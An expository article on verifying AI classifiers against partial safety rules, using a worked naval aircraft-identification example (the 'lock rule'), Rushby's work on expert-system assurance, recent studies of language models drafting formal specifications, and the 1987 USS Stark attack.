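# Verifying classification systems with partial safety rules

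## Why the correct output of a classifier often cannot be specified

A classifier, such as a spam filter or a program that diagnoses disease from symptoms, assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Engineers check whether ordinary software works by comparing it with a specification, a written statement of what the software has to do. Many classifiers have no specification because nobody can write down the right label for every input they may receive. Sometimes people can still write a partial safety rule, which restricts the output for some inputs to prevent a dangerous error and leaves the rest unrestricted. Engineers can then check the classifier against that rule, even when they cannot check whether its labels are correct.

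The difficulty became a practical problem in the 1980s, when companies and armed forces began to use programs that imitated expert judgement. The usual methods of quality control had very little to check these programs' output against. Aircraft identification in air defence shows both the difficulty and a partial solution.

### The identification task

Suppose a warship is tracking every aircraft within a few hundred kilometres. Its identification system labels each one friend, neutral, hostile or unknown. The neutral aircraft are usually airliners. A wrong label can kill people, since the crew may fire on an airliner or hold fire on an attacker. An officer makes the final decision, but this is a limited safeguard. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a survey for NASA, repeats a piece of folklore that people either rely completely on programs that only give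 advice or ignore them altogether.

The system uses several kinds of evidence. The ship's radar supplies a track, the series of positions an aircraft has passed through, which gives the aircraft's speed, height and heading. A map shows whether the aircraft is keeping to an air corridor, a route the authorities have set aside for declared traffic. Identification friend-or-foe (IFF) equipment on the ship transmits a coded question, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft sends back a coded answer. A valid answer, here called an IFF reply, marks the aircraft as friendly. The lack of a reply proves little, because the transponder may have failed or the pilot may have switched it off.

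The remaining evidence comes from the other aircraft's fire-control radar, a radar for aiming weapons. While it searches, its beam sweeps across a wide sector of sky and touches each object only briefly, so the pilot gets a slightly outdated picture of many objects. To lock onto a target, the radar keeps its beam on it, uses the echoes to measure how far the target has drifted from the centre of the beam, and steers the beam to follow. This continuous tracking of a single target, called a radar lock, lets the pilot aim or guide a weapon. A warning receiver on the ship picks up short bursts at intervals from a searching radar and steady illumination from a locked one.

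### What a full specification would have to contain

A designer in the 1980s would probably have built the identification system as a knowledge-based system, a program that stores expert knowledge, often as if-then rules, and uses an inference engine to draw conclusions from it. For example, one rule might classify an aircraft as neutral if it keeps to a corridor at an airliner's speed and emits no fire-control radar. The inference engine finds the rules whose conditions hold, applies them, and passes their conclusions to further rules.

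Rushby gives the example of a program that has the statement C = (F − 32) × 5/9 and a general method for solving equations. It can convert temperatures in either direction, whereas a conventional program would spell out the two calculations separately. A full specification of a task fixes the correct output for every permitted input, and this statement does so for infinitely many temperatures.

No such line exists for aircraft, but one could try a table. It could divide speed into ten bands, height into ten and heading into eight, and record whether the aircraft is inside a corridor, whether its IFF answer is valid, invalid or missing, and whether its fire-control radar is silent, searching or locked on the ship. That makes 10 × 10 × 8 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 14,400 rows for a single moment. The history of the track surely matters too, and five successive moments give about 6 × 10²⁰ rows. A formula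 could fill in a table of any size, as the thermometer shows, but nobody has one for aircraft, and for a great many individual rows nobody could defend an entry.

Verification is checking that a system satisfies its stated rules. Validation is checking that the system, or the stated rule itself, meets the real need. Meseguer and Preece, in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems with Formal Specifications*, repeat the engineers' slogans of "building the system right" for verification and "building the right system" for validation. Usage varies, however, and Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, uses "validation" for the whole process and "verification" only for the tests within it that have a yes-or-no result.

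### Why nobody can fill in the table

The right entry for a row of evidence could mean either the real identity and purpose of the aircraft or the best judgement a competent person could make from the same evidence. Rushby draws this distinction for expert systems generally, and in air defence the two often differ. An airliner with a dead transponder that has strayed from its corridor can produce exactly the same row of evidence as an attacker. If the right entry is the real identity, that row has two right entries, and no classifier that uses only the evidence can always give the one that applies. A specification that a program could meet therefore has to describe good judgement, and one has to consult experts to find out what that is.

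Rushby remarks that in highly uncertain fields experts may agree with each other only 70% of the time, and that it would be odd to demand that a program match any one of them more closely than that. He also cites psychological evidence, reported by Cooke and McDonald, that people often cannot describe their own mental processes accurately. An officer who identifies aircraft very well may therefore dictate rules that differ from the ones the officer uses. Rushby quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who says that rules derived from studying people turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Meseguer and Preece add that end-users, experts and builders each describe the task in their own language and share no complete understanding of it.

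Disputed rows often cannot be settled by finding out afterwards what the aircraft was, because the answer comes too late to help or never comes. Rushby gives the examples of a wrong diagnosis that may be discovered only at the autopsy, or when a mechanic takes the engine apart, and argues that almost any output can look reasonable at the time. Aircraft are even harder to check, because one that approaches, turns round and goes home leaves no record of what its pilot meant to do.

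The way people build such systems also makes their correct output hard to specify. Developers write a prototype, show it to experts, add a rule for each case it gets wrong, and repeat until everyone is fairly satisfied. Much of the knowledge emerges only during this work, so a specification written at the start would omit it. Copying the specification from the finished program would make it useless for checking that program, which would pass by definition.

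Some specifications are missing without good reason. Rushby writes that the ill-defined nature of the tasks precludes, "or is claimed to preclude", precise documents. He quotes Green and Keyes, two specialists in expert systems, who had seen buyers leave out requirements they considered too constraining or not worth the cost. Green and Keyes also say that nobody demands verification of expert systems because nobody knows how to do it, and nobody knows how because nobody demands it.

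For some tasks of this kind, however, people can state the correct answer. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) identified two ways of writing a formal specification for particular classes of expert system, constraint satisfaction and model inversion. Fault-finding in an electrical circuit shows roughly how model inversion would work. Engineers have accurate models for calculating the symptoms that a fault would produce. Diagnosis reasons in the opposite direction, from symptoms to fault, and a diagnosis is acceptable if the fault it names would produce the observed symptoms. Air defence has no comparable model, because nobody can calculate the track a pilot will fly from the pilot's intentions.

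### Why testing and proof both stall

*Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) describes a software test as a sequence of inputs together with the outputs the tester expects. The test signals an error when the actual outputs differ from the expected ones. Without expected outputs, the tester cannot decide whether the software has passed. Suppose an aircraft gives no IFF reply, leaves its corridor and descends towards the ship at 400 knots with its radar off, and the classifier returns "unknown". One examiner would pass the classifier for showing proper caution, while another would fail it for missing an attack.

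When the correct output cannot be specified, reliability may also be impossible to measure. Engineers define software reliability as the probability that a program will run without failure for a stated time under stated conditions, where a failure is a departure from what the user required. If nobody can recognise such departures, nobody can count failures or calculate their rate. Rushby observes that failures of AI systems already in service may go unnoticed for this reason.

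Programs whose correct outputs are unknown existed before expert systems. Rushby recounts two remedies that the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker proposed for such programs, which she called "untestable." One is to test on simplified cases with known answers. For the ship, such a case might be an airliner in mid-corridor with every signal in order. But a classifier can get all the easy cases right and still fail on the hard ones. Reasoning from one case to another is especially risky with knowledge-based systems, because several rules may apply to the same input and the engine needs a strategy for choosing among them. That choice can depend on tiny variations in the input, so very similar inputs may lead to very different outputs.

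Weyuker's other remedy is to write a second program for the same task, perhaps a simpler and slower one, and compare the two programs' outputs. The examiner could then investigate the cases where they disagree, but still wouldn't know which program was right. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because experiments that Rushby cites found that separately written versions of a program tend, to some extent, to share errors. Two identification systems built on the advice of the same school of officers would presumably share many.

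Proof can cover all inputs at once, including those no tester thought of, but it requires both a description of the system and a statement of what should be true of it. Without a specification, we can mostly prove only general properties such as consistency, which means that the classifier never concludes from consistent evidence that the same aircraft is both friend and hostile. Meseguer and Preece compare this with showing that a numerical program never produces a number too large for the machine to store. That is useful to know, but it does not show that the calculation is right, just as a consistent classifier could still label every attacker neutral.

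Some failures, however, are obvious even when the correct output is unknown. Menzies and Pecheur describe Remote Agent, an AI system that NASA put in control of the space probe Deep Space One. After a year of extensive testing, it froze in flight, which was clearly a failure whatever the best plan for the probe was. Two parts of the program that ran in parallel had each come to wait for the other, because of a coincidence of timing that had never occurred in the tests.

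### How badly a system may perform

In his 1988 survey, Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, considered "intelligent cockpit aids" for civil aircraft, none of which existed yet. He accepted that AI software generally had no specification and that every established method of quality assurance needed one. He therefore proposed dividing the requirements into parts.

Rushby first separated service requirements from competency requirements. Competency requirements cover whatever depends on knowledge or on comparison with human skill, and he conceded that these may have to stay vague. His example requires a program to find faults in a machine as competently as the factory's experts. Service requirements cover everything else, including the formats of input and output, the speed of processing, and the explanations that the program must supply. He argued that these can be as exact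 as the requirements on any other software. For the ship, they might require the program to label every new track within two seconds and to record the evidence for each label. A buyer can test whether the program meets these requirements without deciding what the labels should be.

This division sets aside much of the ordinary engineering but leaves the hard part unresolved, so Rushby divided competency again. The desired competency requirement describes how well the system should perform, probably through some comparison with human experts. The minimum competency requirement states precisely "how badly it is allowed to perform". Rushby noted that this minimum requirement has much in common with the safety specifications that engineers write for other systems.

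His example is the Automated Air Load Planning System (AALPS), an expert system that SRI had built to plan how to load an army division's tanks, helicopters and other equipment onto transport aircraft. A planner wants a near-optimal loading, but an optimal loading is hard to define, and it is even harder to tell whether a given plan is one. Some loads leave the aircraft by parachute in flight, and the crew first has to move the heavy pieces around inside the hold. Each move shifts the centre of gravity, and too large a shift makes the aircraft unstable. The minimum competency requirement is therefore that the aircraft's trim, its balance in flight, must stay within certain limits at every stage of the unloading.

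An example with invented numbers shows what the check involves. The aircraft weighs 40 tonnes without its cargo and balances exactly at its reference point. The plan places one 5-tonne vehicle 6 metres ahead of that point and another 6 metres behind it. The centre of gravity is the sum of each mass times its position, divided by the total mass, so it lies at zero at take-off. When the crew rolls the rear vehicle to the ramp, 10 metres behind the reference point, the centre moves to (5 × 6 − 5 × 10) / 50, or 0.4 metres aft. When that vehicle drops, the centre jumps to 30 / 45, about 0.67 metres forward. The crew then rolls the front vehicle to the ramp, and the centre moves to −50 / 45, about 1.11 metres aft. If the aircraft tolerates 0.8 metres either way, the plan fails when the front vehicle reaches the ramp, although the aircraft balances exactly at take-off and after the second drop.

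As Rushby suggested, a separate program can do this arithmetic by reading the finished plan and working through the stages. The program doesn't need to know what makes a loading good or how AALPS arrived at the plan. This is especially useful if AALPS used hundreds of rules that even the people who wrote them find hard to follow.

Rushby expressed only "some hope" that people could sometimes define minimum requirements precisely. He thought this most likely for systems that optimise something, where the best answer is hard to find but an acceptable one is easy to recognise. He also predicted that acceptance of AI software for critical work might depend on having precise and comprehensive minimum requirements and demonstrating that the system meets them. The only supporting example he worked through was AALPS. Two years later, in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation,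 and Recovery*, Rushby and Crow (1990) studied a prototype that diagnosed faults in an astronaut's manoeuvring unit, and explored questions including the verification of safety-related properties.

### The lock rule

The AALPS check does not carry over directly from an optimiser to a classifier. A program can check a loading plan by calculating its centre of gravity, which is a property of the plan itself. A label such as "neutral" is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, so a minimum requirement on a classifier has to connect the label with the input. This means finding a class of inputs for which people who disagree about almost everything else agree that one kind of answer is intolerable.

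Meseguer and Preece give two medical examples of constraints that come from knowledge of the field. A diagnostic program must not ignore a possible life-threatening cause, such as a dangerous bacterium, even if it is unlikely to be the actual cause. A program that recommends treatment must not prescribe a dose that puts the patient's life at risk. A doctor can accept both constraints without being able to specify the right diagnosis or dose.

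The equivalent rule for the ship is the lock rule, which requires the classifier to label as hostile any aircraft that has a radar lock on the defender. The reasons are similar to those for the bacterium. A pilot needs a lock to aim, the crew may have very little time to respond, and if they trust a "neutral" label at that moment, they may lose the ship. A third of the table's 14,400 rows include a lock, so the rule fills in 4,800 entries with "hostile" and leaves the other 9,600 blank. Verifying the classifier against this rule now has a yes-or-no answer. A single permitted input that has a lock but gets any label other than "hostile" proves that the classifier breaks the rule, and engineers call such an input a counterexample.

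The lock rule is still less well founded than the trim limits, which come from the mechanics of flight. It rests on a judgement about what pilots intend when they point a particular kind of radar at a ship, and that judgement could be wrong even if the classifier always follows the rule. Validating that judgement requires evidence of what aircraft and their crews have actually done.

The lock rule is also easy to satisfy in a useless way, which is called trivial compliance. A program that labels every aircraft hostile, including airliners, never breaks the rule, just as a load planner like AALPS would never upset an aircraft's trim if it left all the tanks on the runway. The army would notice that the tanks had been left behind, but a classifier that complies trivially is lethal, and the lock rule alone does not prevent this.

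## Writing partial safety rules that agree with each other

The ship needs further rules to prevent trivial compliance with the lock rule, but two rules that both look sensible may require different labels for the same aircraft. Rushby's wording of the lock rule makes such a conflict likely. He wrote that an aircraft with its fire-control radar locked on you is hostile, "whatever other indications there may be", and those indications may include a valid IFF reply.

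### From dangerous errors to rules

An engineer who writes partial safety rules starts by listing the dangerous errors. On the ship there are at least three. The crew may hold fire on an attacker labeled "friend" or "neutral", or they may fire on their own side or on an airliner because it is labeled "hostile". An airliner that stays "unknown" for a few minutes takes some of the crew's attention, but that error doesn't belong on the list.

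Next, the engineer looks for conditions under which each error would be inexcusable. No classifier can recognise every attacker, since some look exactly like airliners, but missing an attacker that has a radar lock on the ship is much harder to excuse. The classifier must also be able to observe the condition. The rule "If the pilot means to attack, the label must be hostile" is sound in principle, but no classifier could apply it because intentions cannot be observed.

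Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, met this difficulty when they adapted ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, to software that learns from examples. They wrote a formula that classifies an object as a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. A program that receives only pixels cannot apply the formula, because "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian" is. They call this the grounding problem. A rule about "threatening manoeuvres" would have the same problem, but the lock rule mostly avoids it because the warning receiver detects a lock directly.

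An engineer can sometimes replace a condition that is hard to define with a broader one that is easy to define. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, a car has to detect all pedestrians within 10 metres. Nobody can define a pedestrian completely, but every pedestrian is an obstacle, and sensors can detect obstacles of any kind, so the car can detect all obstacles instead. This works if the car only has to avoid hitting people, but not if a collision is unavoidable and the car has to choose which of two obstacles to hit. On the ship, the equivalent would be to label every approaching aircraft hostile, which would label the attackers correctly but the airliners incorrectly.

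The engineer then writes each rule in the form "if this condition holds, the output must lie in this set". Salay and Czarnecki give the general definition. A specification is a pair of conditions, a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the input and output together. A function F complies if, for every input x that satisfies the precondition, the pair (x, F(x)) satisfies the postcondition. For a classifier, the postcondition can simply be a set of allowed labels. A partial safety rule then consists of a condition P and a set A, and it requires that:

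for every permitted input x, if P(x) holds, then F(x) is in A.

In the lock rule, P is "the aircraft has a radar lock on the defender" and A contains only "hostile".

Finally, the engineer checks the rules together. Salay and Czarnecki require a partial specification to admit at least one output for every legal input. For each legal input, the engineer finds every rule whose condition it satisfies and keeps only the labels that all of those rules allow. If no label remains, no classifier can satisfy the rules. If several remain, the classifier may output any of them. The rules agree if at least one label remains for every legal input.

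Salay and Czarnecki also describe rules about a single label in terms of sufficient and necessary conditions. A condition is sufficient for a label if every input that satisfies it must get the label. It is necessary if every input that gets the label must satisfy it. Their sufficient condition for "pedestrian" is having legs, arms, a torso and a head, in a standing posture. It isn't necessary, because a person in a wheelchair is also a pedestrian. Their necessary condition is being less than 8 feet tall, which isn't sufficient because most dogs also meet it. On the ship, the lock rule makes a radar lock sufficient for "hostile". A rule that forbids "hostile" for any aircraft with an IFF reply makes having no reply necessary for "hostile".

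A sufficient condition and a necessary condition for the same label conflict if some permitted input satisfies the first but not the second. A classifier would have to both give that input the label and withhold it, so no classifier can obey both rules. Salay and Czarnecki's pair of conditions for pedestrians conflicts in this way if read strictly. A man on stilts, 9 feet tall in all, has the legs, arms, torso and head, so the classifier must answer yes, but he is over 8 feet, so it must answer no. They guard against such cases by adding that each condition holds only with high likelihood. That is reasonable as a description of pedestrians, but verification needs a yes-or-no answer, so the engineer has to either narrow the condition until it holds without that qualification or accept a rule that is occasionally wrong.

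### An example with four inputs

The ship's table had 14,400 rows, too many to follow by hand, but four yes-or-no inputs are enough to show how rules interact. They record whether the aircraft has a radar lock on the ship, has given an IFF reply, is inside a civil corridor, and is fast, meaning faster than airliners fly. These inputs have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A classifier gives each combination one of four labels, so there are 4¹⁶ = 4,294,967,296 possible classifiers.

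Eight of the inputs include a lock. The lock rule requires the label "hostile" for these and allows any of the four labels for the other eight, so 4⁸ = 65,536 classifiers obey it. Although this is only one in every 65,536 possible classifiers, the classifier that labels every input "hostile" is among them.

This kind of trivial compliance can arise wherever people write down only part of what they want. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that must sort a list. If the specification only requires the output to be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list complies, and a machine can prove it. The missing requirement is that the output contain the same items as the input. On the ship, the missing requirements concern the aircraft that pose no threat.

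An obvious addition is the IFF rule, which forbids the label "hostile" for an aircraft that has given an IFF reply. "Always hostile" now fails, but so does every other classifier. On 4 inputs the aircraft has both a lock and a reply, so the lock rule requires "hostile" and the IFF rule forbids it. This conflict would be harmless if the 4 inputs could never occur, but friendly forces do lock onto each other, so the inputs cannot be excluded.

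Software that checks rules for consistency can miss this clash. In logic, a set of statements is consistent if at least one situation makes them all true. An aircraft with neither a lock nor a reply makes both rules true, because neither rule applies to it. Rushby describes the same problem for the if-then rules inside a program. An engineer needs a stricter check, which confirms that the rules allow at least one label for every permitted input.

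*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes VERIMED, a system that uses the weaker check to audit the safety requirements of medical devices. A language model translates the requirements into logic, usually in the form "if P, then Q". A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, then checks whether all the requirements can be true at once, whether each P can ever hold, whether each requirement can be violated, and whether the other requirements already imply it. As defined, these checks would give no warning about the lock rule or the IFF rule.

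A conflict between rules could also make VERIMED accept contradictory answers, which would be worse than a missed warning. VERIMED tests proposed answers about particular situations, and it accepts an answer if the answer cannot be false when the requirements and the situation both hold. Under the lock rule and the IFF rule together, no aircraft can have both a lock and a reply, so the published test would accept both "hostile" and "not hostile" for such an aircraft. The remedy is to add the situation "lock and reply" to the rules and have the solver check that they can all be true together.

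The engineer now has to decide which rule to limit. If the IFF rule applies only to aircraft without a lock, a friendly aircraft that locks onto the ship is labeled "hostile". If the lock rule applies only to aircraft without a reply, an enemy can escape it by faking a reply. Suppose the engineer limits the lock rule. Then the 4 inputs with a lock and no reply must get "hostile", the 8 inputs with a reply may get any of three labels, and the 4 inputs with neither may get any of the four labels. That leaves 3⁸ × 4⁴ = 1,679,616 classifiers, compared with 65,536 under the original lock rule, so making the rules agree allows many classifiers that the original lock rule excluded.

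Some of the remaining classifiers are dangerous. One labels every aircraft with a reply "friend" and every aircraft without one "hostile". It obeys both rules, but the crew would fire on any airliner that failed to give a valid reply. The engineer therefore adds an airliner rule, which forbids the label "hostile" for any aircraft that is inside a corridor, is not fast and has no lock. The classifier breaks this rule when such an aircraft gives no reply. That input now has three possible labels instead of four, so 3⁹ × 4³ = 1,259,712 classifiers remain.

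The airliner rule needs the words "has no lock". Without them, if an attacker flew down a corridor at an airliner's speed and then locked on without giving a reply, the airliner rule would forbid "hostile" while the restricted lock rule required it. Airliners carry no fire-control radar, so the exception doesn't reduce their protection unless the warning receiver wrongly reports a lock.

The counts are a poor measure of safety because they treat all 16 inputs as equally important. Removing a quarter of the classifiers may be a larger gain than it looks, since a slow aircraft in a corridor with its radar off is probably one of the most common things the ship will meet. The counts are useful for finding out whether any classifier remains and which inputs the rules leave undecided.

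The crude classifier can also satisfy the condition by making an exception for that single input. It would still label everything else without a reply hostile, including an airliner that has left its corridor to avoid a storm. The engineer could drop the corridor from the condition, so that no slow aircraft without a lock may be labelled "hostile". That would leave 3¹⁰ × 4² = 944,784 classifiers, but none of them could warn the crew about a slow bomber before it locked on, and many officers would object. Salay and Czarnecki ask for the strongest partial specification that people can define, to leave as little as possible to machine learning. That is a sound aim for conditions that everybody accepts, but a rule that goes beyond what people agree on will probably force a wrong label sooner or later.

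A classifier that answers "hostile" on the 4 inputs where it must and "unknown" on the other 12 also passes, though it gives the crew almost no help. To exclude it, the engineer would need a rule that forbids "unknown" on some of those 12 inputs. But an unhelpful label is seldom a dangerous error, so excluding such a classifier is mostly a matter for Rushby's desired competency requirement.

### "Must be hostile" or "must not be friend or neutral"

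The restricted lock rule still lets a classifier label an aircraft "friend" while the aircraft's radar is locked on the ship, if the aircraft has replied. The engineer can instead keep the lock rule's original condition and allow more labels. This weak lock rule applies to every aircraft with a lock and forbids only "friend" and "neutral". It agrees with the IFF rule, because "unknown" satisfies both. The table lists the labels that remain when each version of the lock rule is combined with the IFF rule, without the airliner rule. Each combination of lock and reply covers 4 of the 16 inputs.

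| Lock | IFF reply | Original lock rule | Restricted lock rule | Weak lock rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | none | friend, neutral, unknown | unknown |
| Yes | No | hostile | hostile | hostile, unknown |
| No | Yes | friend, neutral, unknown | friend, neutral, unknown | friend, neutral, unknown |
| No | No | any | any | any |
| Classifiers left | | 0 | 1,679,616 | 331,776 |

The choice depends largely on what the crew do when they see "unknown". If the label makes them look harder at the aircraft, the weak lock rule excludes the most important error, false reassurance. It is also easier to defend, because a friendly pilot with a dead transponder may lock onto the ship by mistake, and "hostile" would then be a false and possibly fatal label, while "unknown" would only be cautious. But if the crew have learned to ignore the dozens of unknown tracks on their screens, the weak lock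 rule gives no protection. It also weakens the defence against trivial compliance, because a classifier that always answers "unknown" obeys the weak lock rule, the IFF rule and the airliner rule. The engineer can avoid this by requiring "hostile" for a lock without a reply and "unknown" for a lock with one, which leaves 3⁴ × 4⁴ = 20,736 classifiers before the airliner rule is applied.

Checking the rules two at a time is not enough, because three rules can conflict even when every pair agrees. Suppose an officer adds a rule that a fast aircraft must not be "unknown", because the crew would have no time to investigate it. "Friend" and "neutral" satisfy both this rule and the IFF rule, "hostile" satisfies both this rule and the weak lock rule, and "unknown" satisfies both the IFF rule and the weak lock rule. But when a fast aircraft has a lock and a reply, all three rules apply and no label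 satisfies them all. This happens on 2 of the 16 inputs.

Some rules compare two inputs, so checking each input separately can miss conflicts between rules. Salay and Czarnecki define an invariant as a change to the input that must leave the output the same, such as moving a pedestrian one pixel to the right in an image. On the ship, an engineer might require that the label stay the same when a transponder fails. For an aircraft with a lock, this contradicts the restricted lock rule and the IFF rule, because the label must be "hostile" without a reply and must not be "hostile" with one. Each input still has an allowed label when considered alone, so the conflict appears only when the two are compared. Invariants also don't prevent trivial compliance, since a classifier that gives every input the same label satisfies all of them.

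### Rules that never apply

A rule may agree with all the others only because it never applies. Suppose the warning receiver records a lock as "TRACK" and the engineer's rule tests for "LOCK". The condition is never true, so every classifier obeys the rule and verification succeeds. Such a rule is called vacuous. *LASA* (2025), a paper on using language models to draft security properties for computer chips, gives a standard example, in which a system that never sends a request satisfies the rule that every request eventually leads to a grant. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues published an efficient way to detect vacuous rules in 2001, and commercial verification tools now routinely check for them. To show that a rule like the ship's is not vacuous, the engineer only has to find one permitted input that satisfies its condition.

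This check requires the engineer to keep facts about the world separate from requirements on the machine. Hall and Eiers ran VERIMED on 64 requirements for a dialysis machine. One requires the machine to bypass the patient's filter when the conductivity of the dialysis fluid goes outside its limits. Another requires the conductivity to stay between 12.5 and 16.0 millisiemens per centimetre. If the solver assumes that the conductivity stays within those limits, the bypass is never triggered, and VERIMED flagged the bypass requirement as redundant. But the bypass is for when the machine fails to keep the conductivity within limits. Hall and Eiers treat the flag as a prompt for review, which seems right, because deleting the requirement would remove a safeguard.

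### Rules drafted by language models

Few engineers have the training to write formal rules, so researchers have tested whether language models can produce the first draft. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) asked six models to translate 15 requirements from seven software documents into a logic with terms for "always", "eventually" and "until". Each model received two worked examples and made five attempts at each requirement, and people judged the 450 formulas by hand. Newcomb and Ochoa concluded that general-purpose models are becoming usable assistants for this work, in a process that is only partly automatic.

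The main danger is a well-formed formula that doesn't mean what was intended. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of translating mathematics into the formal language Lean, 87.2% of one system's translations compiled, but only 57.7% passed an evaluation of their meaning. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that no study has reduced errors of meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks, although some of its figures come from models as old as GPT-4o.

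Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, studied rules similar to the lock rule. In these systems, a learned classifier decides who may do what with which document, and a small program refuses any request that matches a list of conditions, whatever the classifier decides. One of the authors and three Claude models wrote such conditions from plain-English descriptions of five access policies. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati then checked each condition against every possible request, up to 794,250 of them in one policy. Where the English contained an explicit restriction, usually with the word "only", 16 of the author's 23 conditions and 63 of the models' 109 refused something that the policy allowed.

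The cause was much the same as in the clash between the lock rule and the IFF rule. One policy states that only the sales department may send, view or search invoices, but another rule in the policy lets auditors read them. Rules like this, found elsewhere in the policy, accounted for 97% of the wrong refusals. Used unchecked, the conditions would have blocked between 16% and 78% of the requests that the two policies with explicit restrictions allow. Random testing might well have missed some of these errors, since a condition that wrongly refuses 400 requests out of 600,000 would pass a test of 1,000 random requests about half the time. Another 12 of the models' 113 conditions were vacuous because they never applied. For example, all three models restricted what registered private receivers could do, although all 16 private receivers in that policy were unregistered.

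Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati had a complete policy to check against. The ship has no such policy, so its engineer can only compare the rules with one another, and will catch a rule that is too broad only if another rule contradicts it about an aircraft it misclassifies. The original lock rule seemed correct until the engineer wrote the IFF rule. Asking several people or models for drafts gives less protection than one might hope, because on 15 of the restrictions, everyone who wrote a condition, human or model, got it wrong.

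A model that can see the program may also copy its mistakes into the rule. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a task in plain English and a C program meant to perform it, then had them write a formal specification without knowing whether the program was correct. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 had errors that a faithful specification would have exposed. Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of those 903. Many of the other specifications contained syntax errors or were too complicated to classify, but 185 of the 2,709 written for wrong programs let the program pass verification. Of these, 74 were too weak to expose the error, and 111 repeated the program's mistake.

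Wang and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the models might do better with it on. Feedback from the verifier helped only a little. With a more elaborate procedure and several rounds of repair, the share of wrong programs that got a faithful specification rose from 25% to 29%, and for GPT-5.5, one of the three models, the repairs slightly reduced it. A partial safety rule is weak on purpose, so weakness matters only if the rule lets through the error it should exclude. Copying faults from the classifier's code into the rule is more serious, because the classifier would then pass a check unwittingly built around those faults. It is probably safer to give the model the list of dangerous errors and the definitions of the inputs, but not the classifier's code.

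An engineer can test a draft rule by translating it back into English. In claimcheck, a tool by Amster and colleagues, one model describes the formal rule without seeing the original requirement, and another compares the description with the requirement. They tested it on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, some faithful and some not. Averaged over faithful and unfaithful pairs, claimcheck scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, while a single model that saw the requirement and formal statement together scored between 79.6% and 84.0%. Most of claimcheck's improvement over a single model with the same hints came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the faulty statements, while that model caught 95.9%. Missing a fault in a safety rule is worse than rechecking a correct one, so an engineer might reasonably use both methods.

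VERIMED also tests whether a requirement's English is ambiguous. The model formalises the same requirement five times, and the solver searches for a situation in which two of the versions disagree. Of the 64 dialysis requirements, 12 produced versions that disagreed. For example, one requirement gave different alarm thresholds for flows of 0 to 200 and 200 to 400 millilitres per minute, and its versions disagreed at exactly 200. After the model reworded the 12 requirements, all the versions agreed, although they may still share a misreading, as the conditions about invoices did.

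Hall and Eiers also put a deliberate fault into each of the 64 requirements, one at a time. One fault reversed an instruction to disconnect the patient and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid fell below 33°C. Every altered set of requirements was still logically consistent. The solver found 63 of the 64 faults, but only by comparing each altered requirement with the original, which an engineer drafting a new rule doesn't have.

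## Checking the radar lock rule against real incidents

A set of rules can be consistent and still rest on a false assumption about the world. The lock rule is based on the assumption that whoever holds a radar lock on the defender is about to attack. Verification cannot test that assumption, so an engineer has to compare the rule with real incidents at sea and in the air.

The engineer collects incidents in which somebody reported a lock and checks whether "hostile" would have been the right label. Incidents in which a crew misjudged an attacker or an innocent aircraft are worth collecting even if nobody reported a lock, because they show which errors the rule would have prevented. When comparing the rule with an incident, the engineer has to use what the instruments showed at each minute, not what investigators learned later. In some well-documented incidents, a ship or a land-based missile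 battery locked onto the defending aircraft. These also count as evidence because Rushby's reasoning applies to them.

### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage F-1 fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The United States was not at war with Iraq, which the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* describes as "practically an ally". Iraqi officials told American investigators that the pilot had fired by radar in the dark, believing the ship was Iranian or helping Iran, and had learned only the next day that it was American.

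Accounts differ on what the ship's warning receiver showed. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the receiver picked up the Mirage's radar at 21:02, and the radar locked onto the Stark for several seconds. The aircraft turned towards the ship at 21:05 and fired its first missile at 21:07. At about 21:08, as the pilot was firing again, the operator heard a second lock that lasted seven to ten seconds. The first missile hit at 21:09.

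The Pentagon's account, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (1987), does not include a lock at 21:02. It says the crew noticed the radar at 21:06, when the aircraft was 27 nautical miles away, and judged that it was only searching. They reported a lock three minutes later. (The Pentagon's clock ran an hour ahead of the Navy's, and the times here follow the Navy's.) A difference between clocks does not explain the disagreement, because the Mirage was 32.5 miles away at 21:05 and 22.5 miles away at 21:07. It would therefore have been about 27 miles away at 21:06, which matches the Pentagon's account.

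A radio call from the Stark supports the earlier lock. Moments before the first missile hit, an officer began the call with the words "we have been locked-on to twice", according to the formal investigation that the U.S. Navy (2018) released. But the officer did not give the time of either lock, and the Navy blacked out most of the findings about the receiver.

The lock rule would have required the right label in both versions, but at different times. If the radar locked on at 21:02, the rule would have required "hostile" five minutes before the first launch and seven minutes before the first hit. If the only lock came near the end, the label would have changed when at least one missile was already in the air. *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes a Pentagon report that put the detection of the lock about a minute before the first hit. A minute would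 still have been useful, because a sailor armed the launchers for chaff, the metal strips that confuse a missile's radar, in about 45 seconds that night.

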